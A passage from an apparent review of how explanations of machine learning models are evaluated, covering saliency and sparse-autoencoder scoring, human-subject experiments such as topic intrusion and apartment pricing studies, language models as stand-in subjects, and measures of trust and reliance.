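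Training fits the model's outputs only to inputs like the training photographs, few of which contained grey patches. The output for a patched photograph may therefore fall because the patch hid something important or because the photograph no longer resembles the training data. The drop combines both effects, so a poor ranking can score well if its patches happen to be disruptive.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of seeing unfamiliar images. They removed pixels from both the training and test images and retrained the model, so that gaps were no longer unusual. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, the retrained model still classified about 64% of test images correctly, compared with 77% for intact images. Several popular explanation methods did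 no better than a random ranking of pixels. But retraining produces a new model, which may rely on different pixels from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

Deletion also goes wrong when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a missed payment, and two credit agencies report the same missed payment. Removing either report doesn't change the decision, even though the missed payment is the only reason for the refusal. Its effect shows up only when both reports are removed.

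In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Richard Tomsett and colleagues used methods from psychological testing to check the reliability of scores of this kind. They found that researchers calculated the scores inconsistently and that this significantly affected the results. The scores could also be statistically unreliable when applied to individual saliency maps. They concluded that rankings of explanation methods based on these scores may be untrustworthy.

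In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues had instead altered the model and left the image unchanged. They replaced the model's trained parameters with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checked whether the saliency map changed. In a separate test, they trained a model on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either case cannot be showing what the original model learned. Some well-known methods failed, producing maps that resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained model. As Nauta and colleagues recount, Adebayo and colleagues warned that people may mistake highlighted edges for an explanation because the edges trace the object they expected.

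Later researchers found that these checks prove less than they seemed to. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some failures came from the choice of task. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can easily pass the random-parameter test. They also showed that randomizing the upper layers tends to preserve strong signals from the lower layers, so even a faithful map should not change completely. The random-parameter test can still expose a method that ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank the others.

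### Descriptions of neurons and features

Saliency maps concern a model's inputs, but some researchers try to describe what happens inside a neural network, one part at a time. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, called its activation. Researchers describe in words what makes the activation high, for example "terms related to measurements".

Many neurons are hard to describe this way because they respond to several unrelated things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its data than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a research series from the AI company Anthropic, sets out this hypothesis.

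A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these combinations. It takes the list of activations *x* from one layer of the original network and approximates it as a sum:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations that researchers hope corresponds to a meaningful feature, and each *z* measures how strongly that feature is present. In the basic version, training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the *z* values, so that most of them are zero for any one input. The autoencoder consists of an encoder, which calculates the *z* values, and a decoder, which holds the patterns.

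There are too many features for people to describe by hand. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Researchers therefore have a language model read the passages in which a feature is most active and write the description. EleutherAI, a research organization, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features this way with an open model would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

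Researchers also use automated scores to judge how good the descriptions are. The earliest of the current scores, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for single neurons, uses simulated activations. A language model sees only the description and some text, and estimates how active the neuron will be at each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations, so it approaches 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. Estimating a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so later researchers turned the task into a set of yes-or-no questions.

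In a detection test, the language model reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages, 50 that activated it and 50 chosen at random from those that did not. The score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give about 50%. In a related test called fuzzing, the language model sees each passage with particular tokens marked and decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

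Random passages let an overly broad description score too well on detection. Suppose a feature responds only to prime numbers but its description is "mathematics". The language model will answer yes to all 50 passages about primes and no to nearly all the random ones, since few will be about mathematics. The description will score close to 100%. A fairer test would include passages about other parts of mathematics.

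Simulation and detection both concern what activates a feature, but a feature that responds to a topic may have little influence on what the network writes about it. Output-based tests therefore examine which tokens the feature makes more likely. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, build descriptions partly from this evidence, but they warn that the tokens can be noisy and say they have no way to validate them.

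Golimblevskaia and colleagues also object that using a language model to explain another network replaces one black box with another. The explanation depends on the prompt, the text the researchers choose and the explaining model, which may produce something as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". One of their methods, WeightLens, derives descriptions directly from the network's parameters. For features that respond to particular tokens, it matched or outperformed existing methods. They still used a language model to judge the descriptions.

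### Testing the scores on random networks

A score that reflects what a network has learned should be lower for a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using Pythia, a set of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

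They compared each trained network with three random versions. In the first, they redrew every parameter at random, keeping the average and spread of the trained values. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when text enters and leaves the network. The third was the network before training. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained network with new random noise every time the token appeared, so a repeated token entered the network in a different form each time.

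Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, at several layers of every network. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write the descriptions, and scored them mainly by fuzzing. The scores for random networks were far closer to those for trained networks than to those for the control. This pattern held across model sizes and when they repeated part of the experiment with a billion tokens.

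A likely reason is that a random network still processes real text. Each token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so a feature can single out that token even though the network has learned nothing about it. One feature from a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model missed this pattern and described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

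To look for differences that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. With logarithms to base 2, it is 3 for a feature spread evenly over eight tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay low. Only the trained networks had features that were spread over many tokens and still received high-scoring descriptions. Trained and random networks therefore did differ, but the average score hid the difference.

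Several researchers replied online that the result was less surprising than it sounded. In the discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter explains that single-token features are the easiest to score, because a language model can predict where a known token occurs. Another quotes a test that Anthropic published in 2023, using a very small network with random parameters. It also produced many single-token features, and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. The commenters blame the scoring method and defend sparse autoencoders. Their view is compatible with that of Heap and colleagues, who write that a high average score does not prove that researchers have found complex, learned features, and that trained networks may still contain them.

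Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In the mildest version, they set the decoder's patterns at random and limited how far each could turn during training. These autoencoders had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The partly randomized autoencoders also came close on other measures, including a test of whether changing a feature changes the facts a model states. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

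The mild version still allowed a good deal of learning, since each pattern could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point and the encoder could learn freely. Fixing one half of the autoencoder completely gave worse results. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features had detection scores above 0.7. The scores are therefore sensitive to learning, but barely to whether the patterns have moved far from where they began.

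Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They invented 3,200 features, mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. A standard score for autoencoders is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (squared error of the approximation ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder had an explained variance of about 0.71. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Explained variance depended mostly on the common features, so an autoencoder could miss most of the others and still appear successful.

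### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

Nauta and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations when they publish a new method. They searched the titles of papers from 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and collected 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects, 361 remained, and 312 of these introduced an explanation method. Of those 312, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five included a study with users.

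They also argue that explanation quality has many parts and that researchers should measure them separately. From earlier writing on the subject they drew up 12 properties:

| Group | Property | What it means for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | It is true to what the model did |
| | Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
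| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
| | Covariate complexity | It uses concepts that people understand, related in simple ways |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format and organization make it clear |
| | Confidence | It includes how certain the model or the explanation is |
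| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | It agrees with what people already know and believe |
| | Controllability | The user can interact with it or change it |

Counts of weights and nodes measure compactness, and deletion tests measure correctness. Some of Nauta and colleagues' 12 properties conflict. A complete explanation of a large model cannot be compact, and if a model has learned something absurd, a correct explanation of it will not be coherent. Adding the 12 scores into one total would hide these conflicts. The list also covers only the explanation itself, leaving out fairness, causality and ethical decision-making, so a method could do well on all 12 properties and still not provide much of what Lipton says people want.

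A more recent count found a much smaller share of papers with human evaluations. Ashley Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers by keyword. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 reported one, or 0.7% of the total. This does not mean that user studies became rarer after 2020, because Suh and colleagues searched a much wider literature and their keywords may have missed some studies. Nauta and colleagues counted only new methods at leading conferences, and they did not include the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

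Neither count shows how often researchers meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that earlier work validate a proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt methods at an early stage and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A paper without its own user study can meet the condition by relying on an earlier one. Support for the scores in this section is uneven. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* reports a link between operations and working time, which gives some support for counting a model's parts. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst cite convention for their points system. EleutherAI reports that language models and people write similar descriptions of features, but the same passages could mislead both.

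Some researchers think people should not be involved at all. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect, and so penalize a method that accurately reports a model's odd behaviour. This is a good reason not to validate a deletion test by asking people which explanation they like. Researchers can instead validate the test on artificial models whose important inputs they already know, much as Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on features they had invented. The argument applies less to size and sparsity. Researchers count weights and nodes because they expect people to understand smaller models better, and they can test that expectation by having people predict what the models will do.

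## Scores taken from people's performance

Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation by giving them a task that depends on it and counting how often they succeed. This measures understanding more directly than counting a model's weights or nodes. But the score also depends on the task, and a task that is cheap to run online may need different skills from the work people would use the explanation for.

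### Four simplified tasks

The easiest task to run is binary forced choice, in which people choose the better of two explanations. No choice counts as right or wrong, so even a Bradley–Terry scale built from many choices measures people's opinions rather than their performance.

In forward simulation, people look at examples of how a model behaves and then predict its output. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, so if a lending model wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, the right answer is "refuse". *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a version with 20 test cases and hid the AI's decision in all of them so that people couldn't copy it. According to the paper, an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature, so someone with a low score may still have understood the explanation well.

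In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, people see an applicant, the model's refusal and the explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. The researcher makes that change and runs the model again to see whether it approves. The question is close to what a refused applicant wants to know, but the answers are harder to score because many can be correct. Someone who doesn't understand the model could suggest multiplying the applicant's income by a hundred, and that might win approval.

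In an intrusion test, people look for an item that the researcher has added to the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim class this as a form of forward simulation, since people can find the intruder only if they understand what the real output looks like. The test comes from research on topic models, where its result surprised the people who devised it.

### Topic models that predict well and read badly

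Researchers use topic models to look for themes in a collection of unlabelled documents. A topic model represents each topic as a set of word probabilities, and each document as a mixture of topics. If "film", "theater" and "director" have high probabilities in a topic, a reader will probably take it to be about cinema. Researchers used to show a few lists of high-probability words as evidence that the topics meant something. To score a model, they usually measured how well it predicted the words in new documents, which does not test whether the topics make sense to anyone.

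Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, compared that number with people's judgement. They used three types of model: probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) and the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together. They trained each type with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and on 10,000 from Wikipedia, keeping a fifth of the articles for testing.

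Their first test, word intrusion, has three steps:

1. The researcher picks a topic at random and takes its five most probable words.
2. The researcher adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that people can't spot it merely because it is rare.
3. People see the six words in random order and choose the one that does not belong.

The score for a topic is the share of people who choose the intruder. If the words are the names of five animals and "apple", nearly everyone will choose "apple". One topic from the newspaper articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven out of eight people chose "taxis" instead of the intruder.

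The second test, topic intrusion, concerns the match between topics and documents. People read an article's title and first few sentences, then see four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the article according to the model, and the fourth is a random topic with a low share. People choose the one that does not belong. The score for each answer is

log(share of the real intruder) − log(share of the topic the person chose)

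and Chang and colleagues average it over everyone who saw the article. A person who finds the intruder scores 0. If the intruder has a share of 1% and the person chooses a topic with a share of 20%, the score is log(0.01 ÷ 0.20), or about −3, so a choice that contradicts the model more strongly costs more. The article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well. The article titled "Book" scored badly, because it covers history, science and commerce, and people did not divide it up as the model had.

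The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen text best. With 150 topics, it gave the words in unseen Wikipedia articles an average rank of 852 out of 15,273, compared with 930 for LDA and 945 for pLSI. But its topics generally did worst in both human tests. Models that predicted unseen text better tended to score lower on word intrusion. A researcher who chooses a model by its predictions could therefore end up with topics that people find harder to interpret.

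The test itself may explain part of the correlated topic model's poor result. Chang and colleagues note that the intruder might come from a closely related topic and so fit in quite well. People would then find it harder to spot the intruder for a model designed to find related topics than for the other models. This explanation applies to only one of the three models, and the conclusion that prediction is a poor guide to readability doesn't depend on it.

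Chang and colleagues also tested whether a computer could predict people's answers. Word intrusion scores were lower for topics whose words had many dictionary meanings, with a correlation of about −0.24, and slightly higher for topics whose words were close in meaning, with a correlation of about 0.11. Both correlations were too weak for either measure to replace human judgement. Chang and colleagues suggested building a better automatic substitute for that judgement, or training topic models on it directly.

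### Testing explanations on the real task

Grouping words into topics is sometimes a model's whole purpose, but most explanations are meant to help with another task. In application-grounded evaluation, researchers score performance on that task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of judging software that offers homework hints by how well students do on a later test. Experts who have little time can do part of the real task.

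Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a demanding baseline, people's performance with explanations written by other people. Suppose loan officers catch 60% of a model's mistakes with no explanation, 66% with explanations from software and 80% with explanations from an experienced colleague. The software's explanations raise the rate by 6 points and the colleague's raise it by 20, so the software provides less than a third of the help that a good explanation could give.

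Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) present a tool that displays a model's rules beside scores for the importance of its inputs, so that an expert can see where the two disagree. They evaluated it with three specialists and describe this as closest to application-grounded evaluation. The specialists found the tool useful for identifying influential inputs and for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one with no background in explainable AI had more trouble linking the rules to the scores. Three experts' opinions can reveal problems with a design, but researchers would need to compare decisions made with and without the tool to know whether it improves them.

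### Predicting an AI's answer and deciding with its help

Forward simulation is much easier to run than a real task, so it matters whether the same explanations score best on both. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave people both kinds of task, using the same 24 photographs of plates of food and the same simulated AI. The AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time.

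Each of the AI's judgements came with one of two types of explanation. One showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, such as avocado and bacon, so that people could apply what they knew about each. Each person saw one type for 12 photographs and the other for the remaining 12. Some explanations revealed a mistake. In one case, people could see from the similar plates that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

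For the proxy task, Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept 183, after excluding those who failed simple questions such as what colour the sky is. They told participants the true fat content of each plate and asked what the AI would decide. For the real task, they recruited 113 others and kept 102. These participants had to judge the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

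| Task | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the fat content | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
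| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI preferred the similar plates, while people who had to judge the food preferred the ingredient lists. The second group also trusted the AI more with ingredient lists, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. A designer who relied on the second group's opinions would have chosen the explanation that left users more exposed to errors. The first group's task, forward simulation, would have shown no difference in performance between the two explanations.

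Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is mental effort. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a plate of food can accept the AI's recommendation without doing so. People tend to avoid thinking hard when they don't have to. Participants said that ingredient lists took more thought in the proxy task, and they may have skipped that thought in the real task and gone along with the AI.

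A third study gave this idea some support by accident. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while doing the real task. Eight preferred the similar plates, a result that matched the proxy task rather than the real one. Researchers often use thinking aloud to study how people reason, but here it seems to have changed their reasoning, probably because talking about each explanation made them pay attention to it.

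The difference in catching errors rests on little data. If the AI's mistakes were spread as they were in the proxy task, each person saw only three of them with each type of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Still, the experiments cover only one task and a simulated AI. They show that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often.

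### Simulating a model and correcting its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a larger set of experiments to test whether people who can predict a model's output also know when to disagree with it. In the four experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance.

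They varied how they presented the model. Some people saw a model with two inputs, which worked as follows:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Others saw a model with eight inputs, including the distance to the subway. Within each group, half the people saw the weights and half saw only the predictions. The researchers matched the two models so that their rounded predictions were the same for nearly every apartment. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference in people's answers therefore had to come from how the models were presented.

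The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model to help them. The participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two scores:

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|

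deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

People who saw the weights of the two-input model had the lowest simulation error, as expected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also expected these people's predictions to be closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. This would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups, but they had only enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

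The last apartment tested whether people could spot a mistake. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two-input model priced it like this:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would have priced the same apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no true price, but an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom home is hard to defend. People who saw the model's weights could see exactly how much each bathroom added, yet they corrected the price less than people who did not see the weights.

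A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and later revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

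Weight of advice measures how far people move their estimate toward a model's prediction. Someone who changes an estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1,000,000 has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Weight of advice was not significantly higher for the simple model with visible weights than for the eight-input model with hidden weights, but people who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting the mistake.

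One possible reason is that people who judge an apartment for themselves first are more likely to notice that it is odd. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave a fourth group of 800 people the two-input model and warned half of them about unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the model's weights again corrected it less than people who didn't, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. This suggests that the weights had drawn people's attention away from the apartment.

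The weights did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing that the model overpriced extra bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for faults and had time to do so, while the participants had twelve apartments to price for a flat fee of a few dollars. The experiments are strong evidence that people who can simulate a model well will not necessarily correct its mistakes well. Because they used one kind of model, one task and no professional valuers, they are much weaker evidence that visible weights do harm in general.

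### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many later experiments have measured decisions directly, and their results depend a good deal on which groups are compared. In Haag's (2025) meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, people did better with explainable AI than without it, but the explanations were not the main reason. The journal version, Haag (2026), covers 4,589 participants and compares people who had explainable AI with people who had no help. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

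The results from Buçinca and colleagues show why the baseline matters. People judged 46% of the plates correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Explainable AI therefore improved accuracy by 28 points compared with no AI, and by 6 points compared with recommendations alone. Those 6 points were statistically significant, but they only brought people to about the 75% that the AI achieved by itself.

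Adding explanations to an AI's predictions often improves people's performance little or not at all. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) found that explanations often brought no improvement over predictions alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve average accuracy either. People followed the AI more often, and in some conditions the increase was at least as large for its wrong predictions as for its right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

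Professional training does not necessarily change this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses experiments with 16 kinds of explanation, 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. In one dataset, dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. A procedure that combines independent judgements from people and the AI raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 comparisons. An organization that wants explanations only to improve decisions may do better with this procedure.

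In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports with help from an AI. Their majority-vote answers were more likely to match the experts' when the AI gave explanations.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for such differences, based on a reanalysis of two experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three types of explanation reliably helped. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations added almost nothing. The paper attributes the difference to how much new information the explanations could give people. Most people can recognize a complaint without help, but deception is much harder to detect. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews in *Beyond AI advice*, unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time, barely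 better than guessing.

Researchers can apply this account by first testing a small group without explanations to find out what people miss, then choosing explanations that supply it. They can also show the prediction first and then the explanation, as in the first study of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), so that any change in a person's answer at the second step is due to the explanation.

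Most of these experiments are short, but people who use a system at work may learn over months when to attend to its explanations. They can learn this only if they find out which decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten earlier studies that gave people such feedback during the main task, and only four of them tested explanations. The disappointing averages may therefore be weak evidence about experienced users.

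### Language models as stand-in subjects

Since experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have given the same tasks to language models. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a user study that had compared counterfactual and causal explanations, using seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions. How closely they matched people depended on the model and on settings such as whether it kept a memory of earlier questions.

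A published study is a favourable test of language models as substitutes for people, because the researchers know which answer to look for. When nobody has run the study with people, a negative result is hard to interpret. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave two language models a forward simulation task, which required them to place each output in one of four ranges, from small to very large. In 720 attempts, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 38% to 42% with various kinds of explanation, and the differences were not significant. Answering "medium" every time would have been right 48% of the time, since 29 of the 60 cases were in that range. Only a test with people could show whether the explanations were useless or these language models were unable to use them.

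Simulated people also tend to be easier to please than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, in which an AI agent had to help the user. The simulated users behaved more alike, gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. The tasks did not involve explanations, but a study of explanations could have the same problem. Buçinca and colleagues attribute their result to people's reluctance to make an effort, whereas a more cooperative simulated subject might read every explanation carefully.

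In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The language models' answers then differed noticeably from people's, even for CENTAUR, a model further trained on human responses from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against people for every new application.

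Researchers do not always check whether a language model responds to explanations as the people it simulates would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several checks in use, such as asking people to rate how believable simulated behaviour is or to guess whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model could pass both checks and still respond to an explanation differently from a doctor or a loan officer.

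A more modest plan is to use language models alongside people. *Large Language Models* (2024), which applies econometric methods, argues that simulated subjects can extend a human sample but not fully replace it. Suppose an explanation raises simulated subjects' accuracy by 10 points on each of 50 tasks. The researcher repeats five of the tasks with people and finds a rise of only 2 points. If the gap is about the same on the other 45 tasks, the researcher can subtract 8 points from those results. The correction depends on that assumption, so the five tasks should be a fair sample of the 50.

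### Filling in the table of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim's table, with a row for each real task and a column for each method of explanation, is another way to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Suppose rules raise accuracy by 4 points in bedside diagnosis and by 12 points in an audit of loan decisions, while examples raise it by 2 points in diagnosis. If one factor explains the whole table, the rows are proportional, and examples should raise accuracy in the audit by

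12 × 2 ÷ 4 = 6 points

A researcher can then run the experiment to check the prediction. The calculation does not identify what the factor is. It might be time, since an auditor can study an explanation for hours and a doctor at the bedside cannot. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect researchers to form such guesses from what similar rows have in common, then test them with cheaper experiments. For time, those experiments would vary only the time available.

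The food experiment suggests that a single factor will not be enough. If we treat the cases where the AI was right and those where it was wrong as two tasks, a single factor would require the ratio of accuracy with similar plates to accuracy with ingredient lists to be the same in both. The ratio was 0.96 when the AI was right (78% against 81%) and 1.31 when it was wrong (63% against 48%). Two factors would reproduce these four numbers exactly, but they can do that for any table with two rows and two columns, so the fit would not show that two factors are enough. To learn anything from the factors, researchers need many more tasks and methods than factors.

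Researchers have run many experiments that might go into such a table, but the results are often not comparable. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* reports a systematic review that began with 26,290 records and included 229 articles on experiments with people. Some researchers compare giving people explanations with giving them no help, while others compare it with giving them an AI's predictions. A percentage of correct decisions also can't be compared with a rating of trust. Results can depend on procedure too. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model in the first two experiments but not in the third, where they had made their own estimates first. The task and the method of explanation were the same, so a table organized only by those two would put both results in the same cell.

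Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed shared collections of real problems, like the public datasets researchers use to compare models. One might contain clinical cases in which the doctor knows things about the patient that the system does not. Another might contain loan decisions in which the system has to help a lawyer find discrimination. Each would come with experts who had agreed to take part in evaluations. If each collection also specified the procedure and the baseline, researchers in different places could compare their results directly.

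## Lipton's five criteria put to measurement

Researchers could compare explanation methods on a shared set of loan decisions, but they would still have to decide whether to score trust, fairness or something else. Lipton named five such aims but proposed no scores for them. Researchers have since found ways to measure parts of all five, though these often capture only one of several things people mean by each term.

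### Trust

Lipton considers several things that people might mean by trust in a model, and each suggests a different measurement.

| Meaning of trust | Possible score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model is accurate | Accuracy on test data | Cases unlike the test data |
| Feeling at ease with the model | Ratings on a questionnaire | Whether the feeling is justified |
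| Confidence that the model serves the real objective | Success against written requirements | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Readiness to hand over control | Share of cases that people get right and the model gets wrong | How serious each mistake is |

Lipton illustrates a gap between accuracy and the real objective with a model that forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. The force may trust the forecasts to be accurate but not trust the model to account for racial bias in its training data. Accuracy also does not show whether the forecasts feed a cycle in which some neighbourhoods get more patrols and therefore more arrests.

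Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, proposes a way to score trust in the real objective. The person relying on the model writes a contract that specifies the cases the model will meet, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. The score is the estimated probability that the model will fulfil the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour:

trustworthiness = P(model fulfils the contract | evidence)

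The evidence can include test results on unfamiliar data and mathematical proofs about the model. Shen argues that people can gather enough evidence by running the model, without knowing how it works. Heart patients, for example, check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to trust the device. On this view, interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, though Shen accepts that it can help when the contract is incomplete.

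Shen admits that ethical principles are hard to write as computable tasks, but wants people to keep trying. Lipton's argument starts from objectives that nobody has managed to write down, so Shen's score works best where someone has already solved that problem. A police force could write a contract about forecasting errors today, but it would have to define over-policing before the contract could cover it.

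Readiness to hand over control depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose doctors read 1,000 scans and get 900 right, and two models each get 920 right. All 80 of model A's mistakes are on scans the doctors also got wrong, but 70 of model B's 80 mistakes are on scans the doctors got right. A hospital that hands over to model A loses no correct readings, while a supervising doctor could in principle catch 70 of model B's mistakes. Both models are 92% accurate, but of the scans the doctors read correctly, A misreads 0% and B about 8%. To calculate this share, researchers need people to judge the same cases as the model, and a reliable answer for each case.

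Researchers measure feelings of trust with questionnaires. Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published a widely used one in 2000. It has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7, including "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". Shen would object to the statement about integrity, since a tool has no values to keep to. But if the aim is to learn whether people feel at ease, their answers are relevant even when the feeling makes little sense.

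The answers say less about what people will do with the model's advice. Buçinca and colleagues' participants gave higher trust ratings when they saw ingredient lists, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Researchers can measure behaviour with two reliance rates:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

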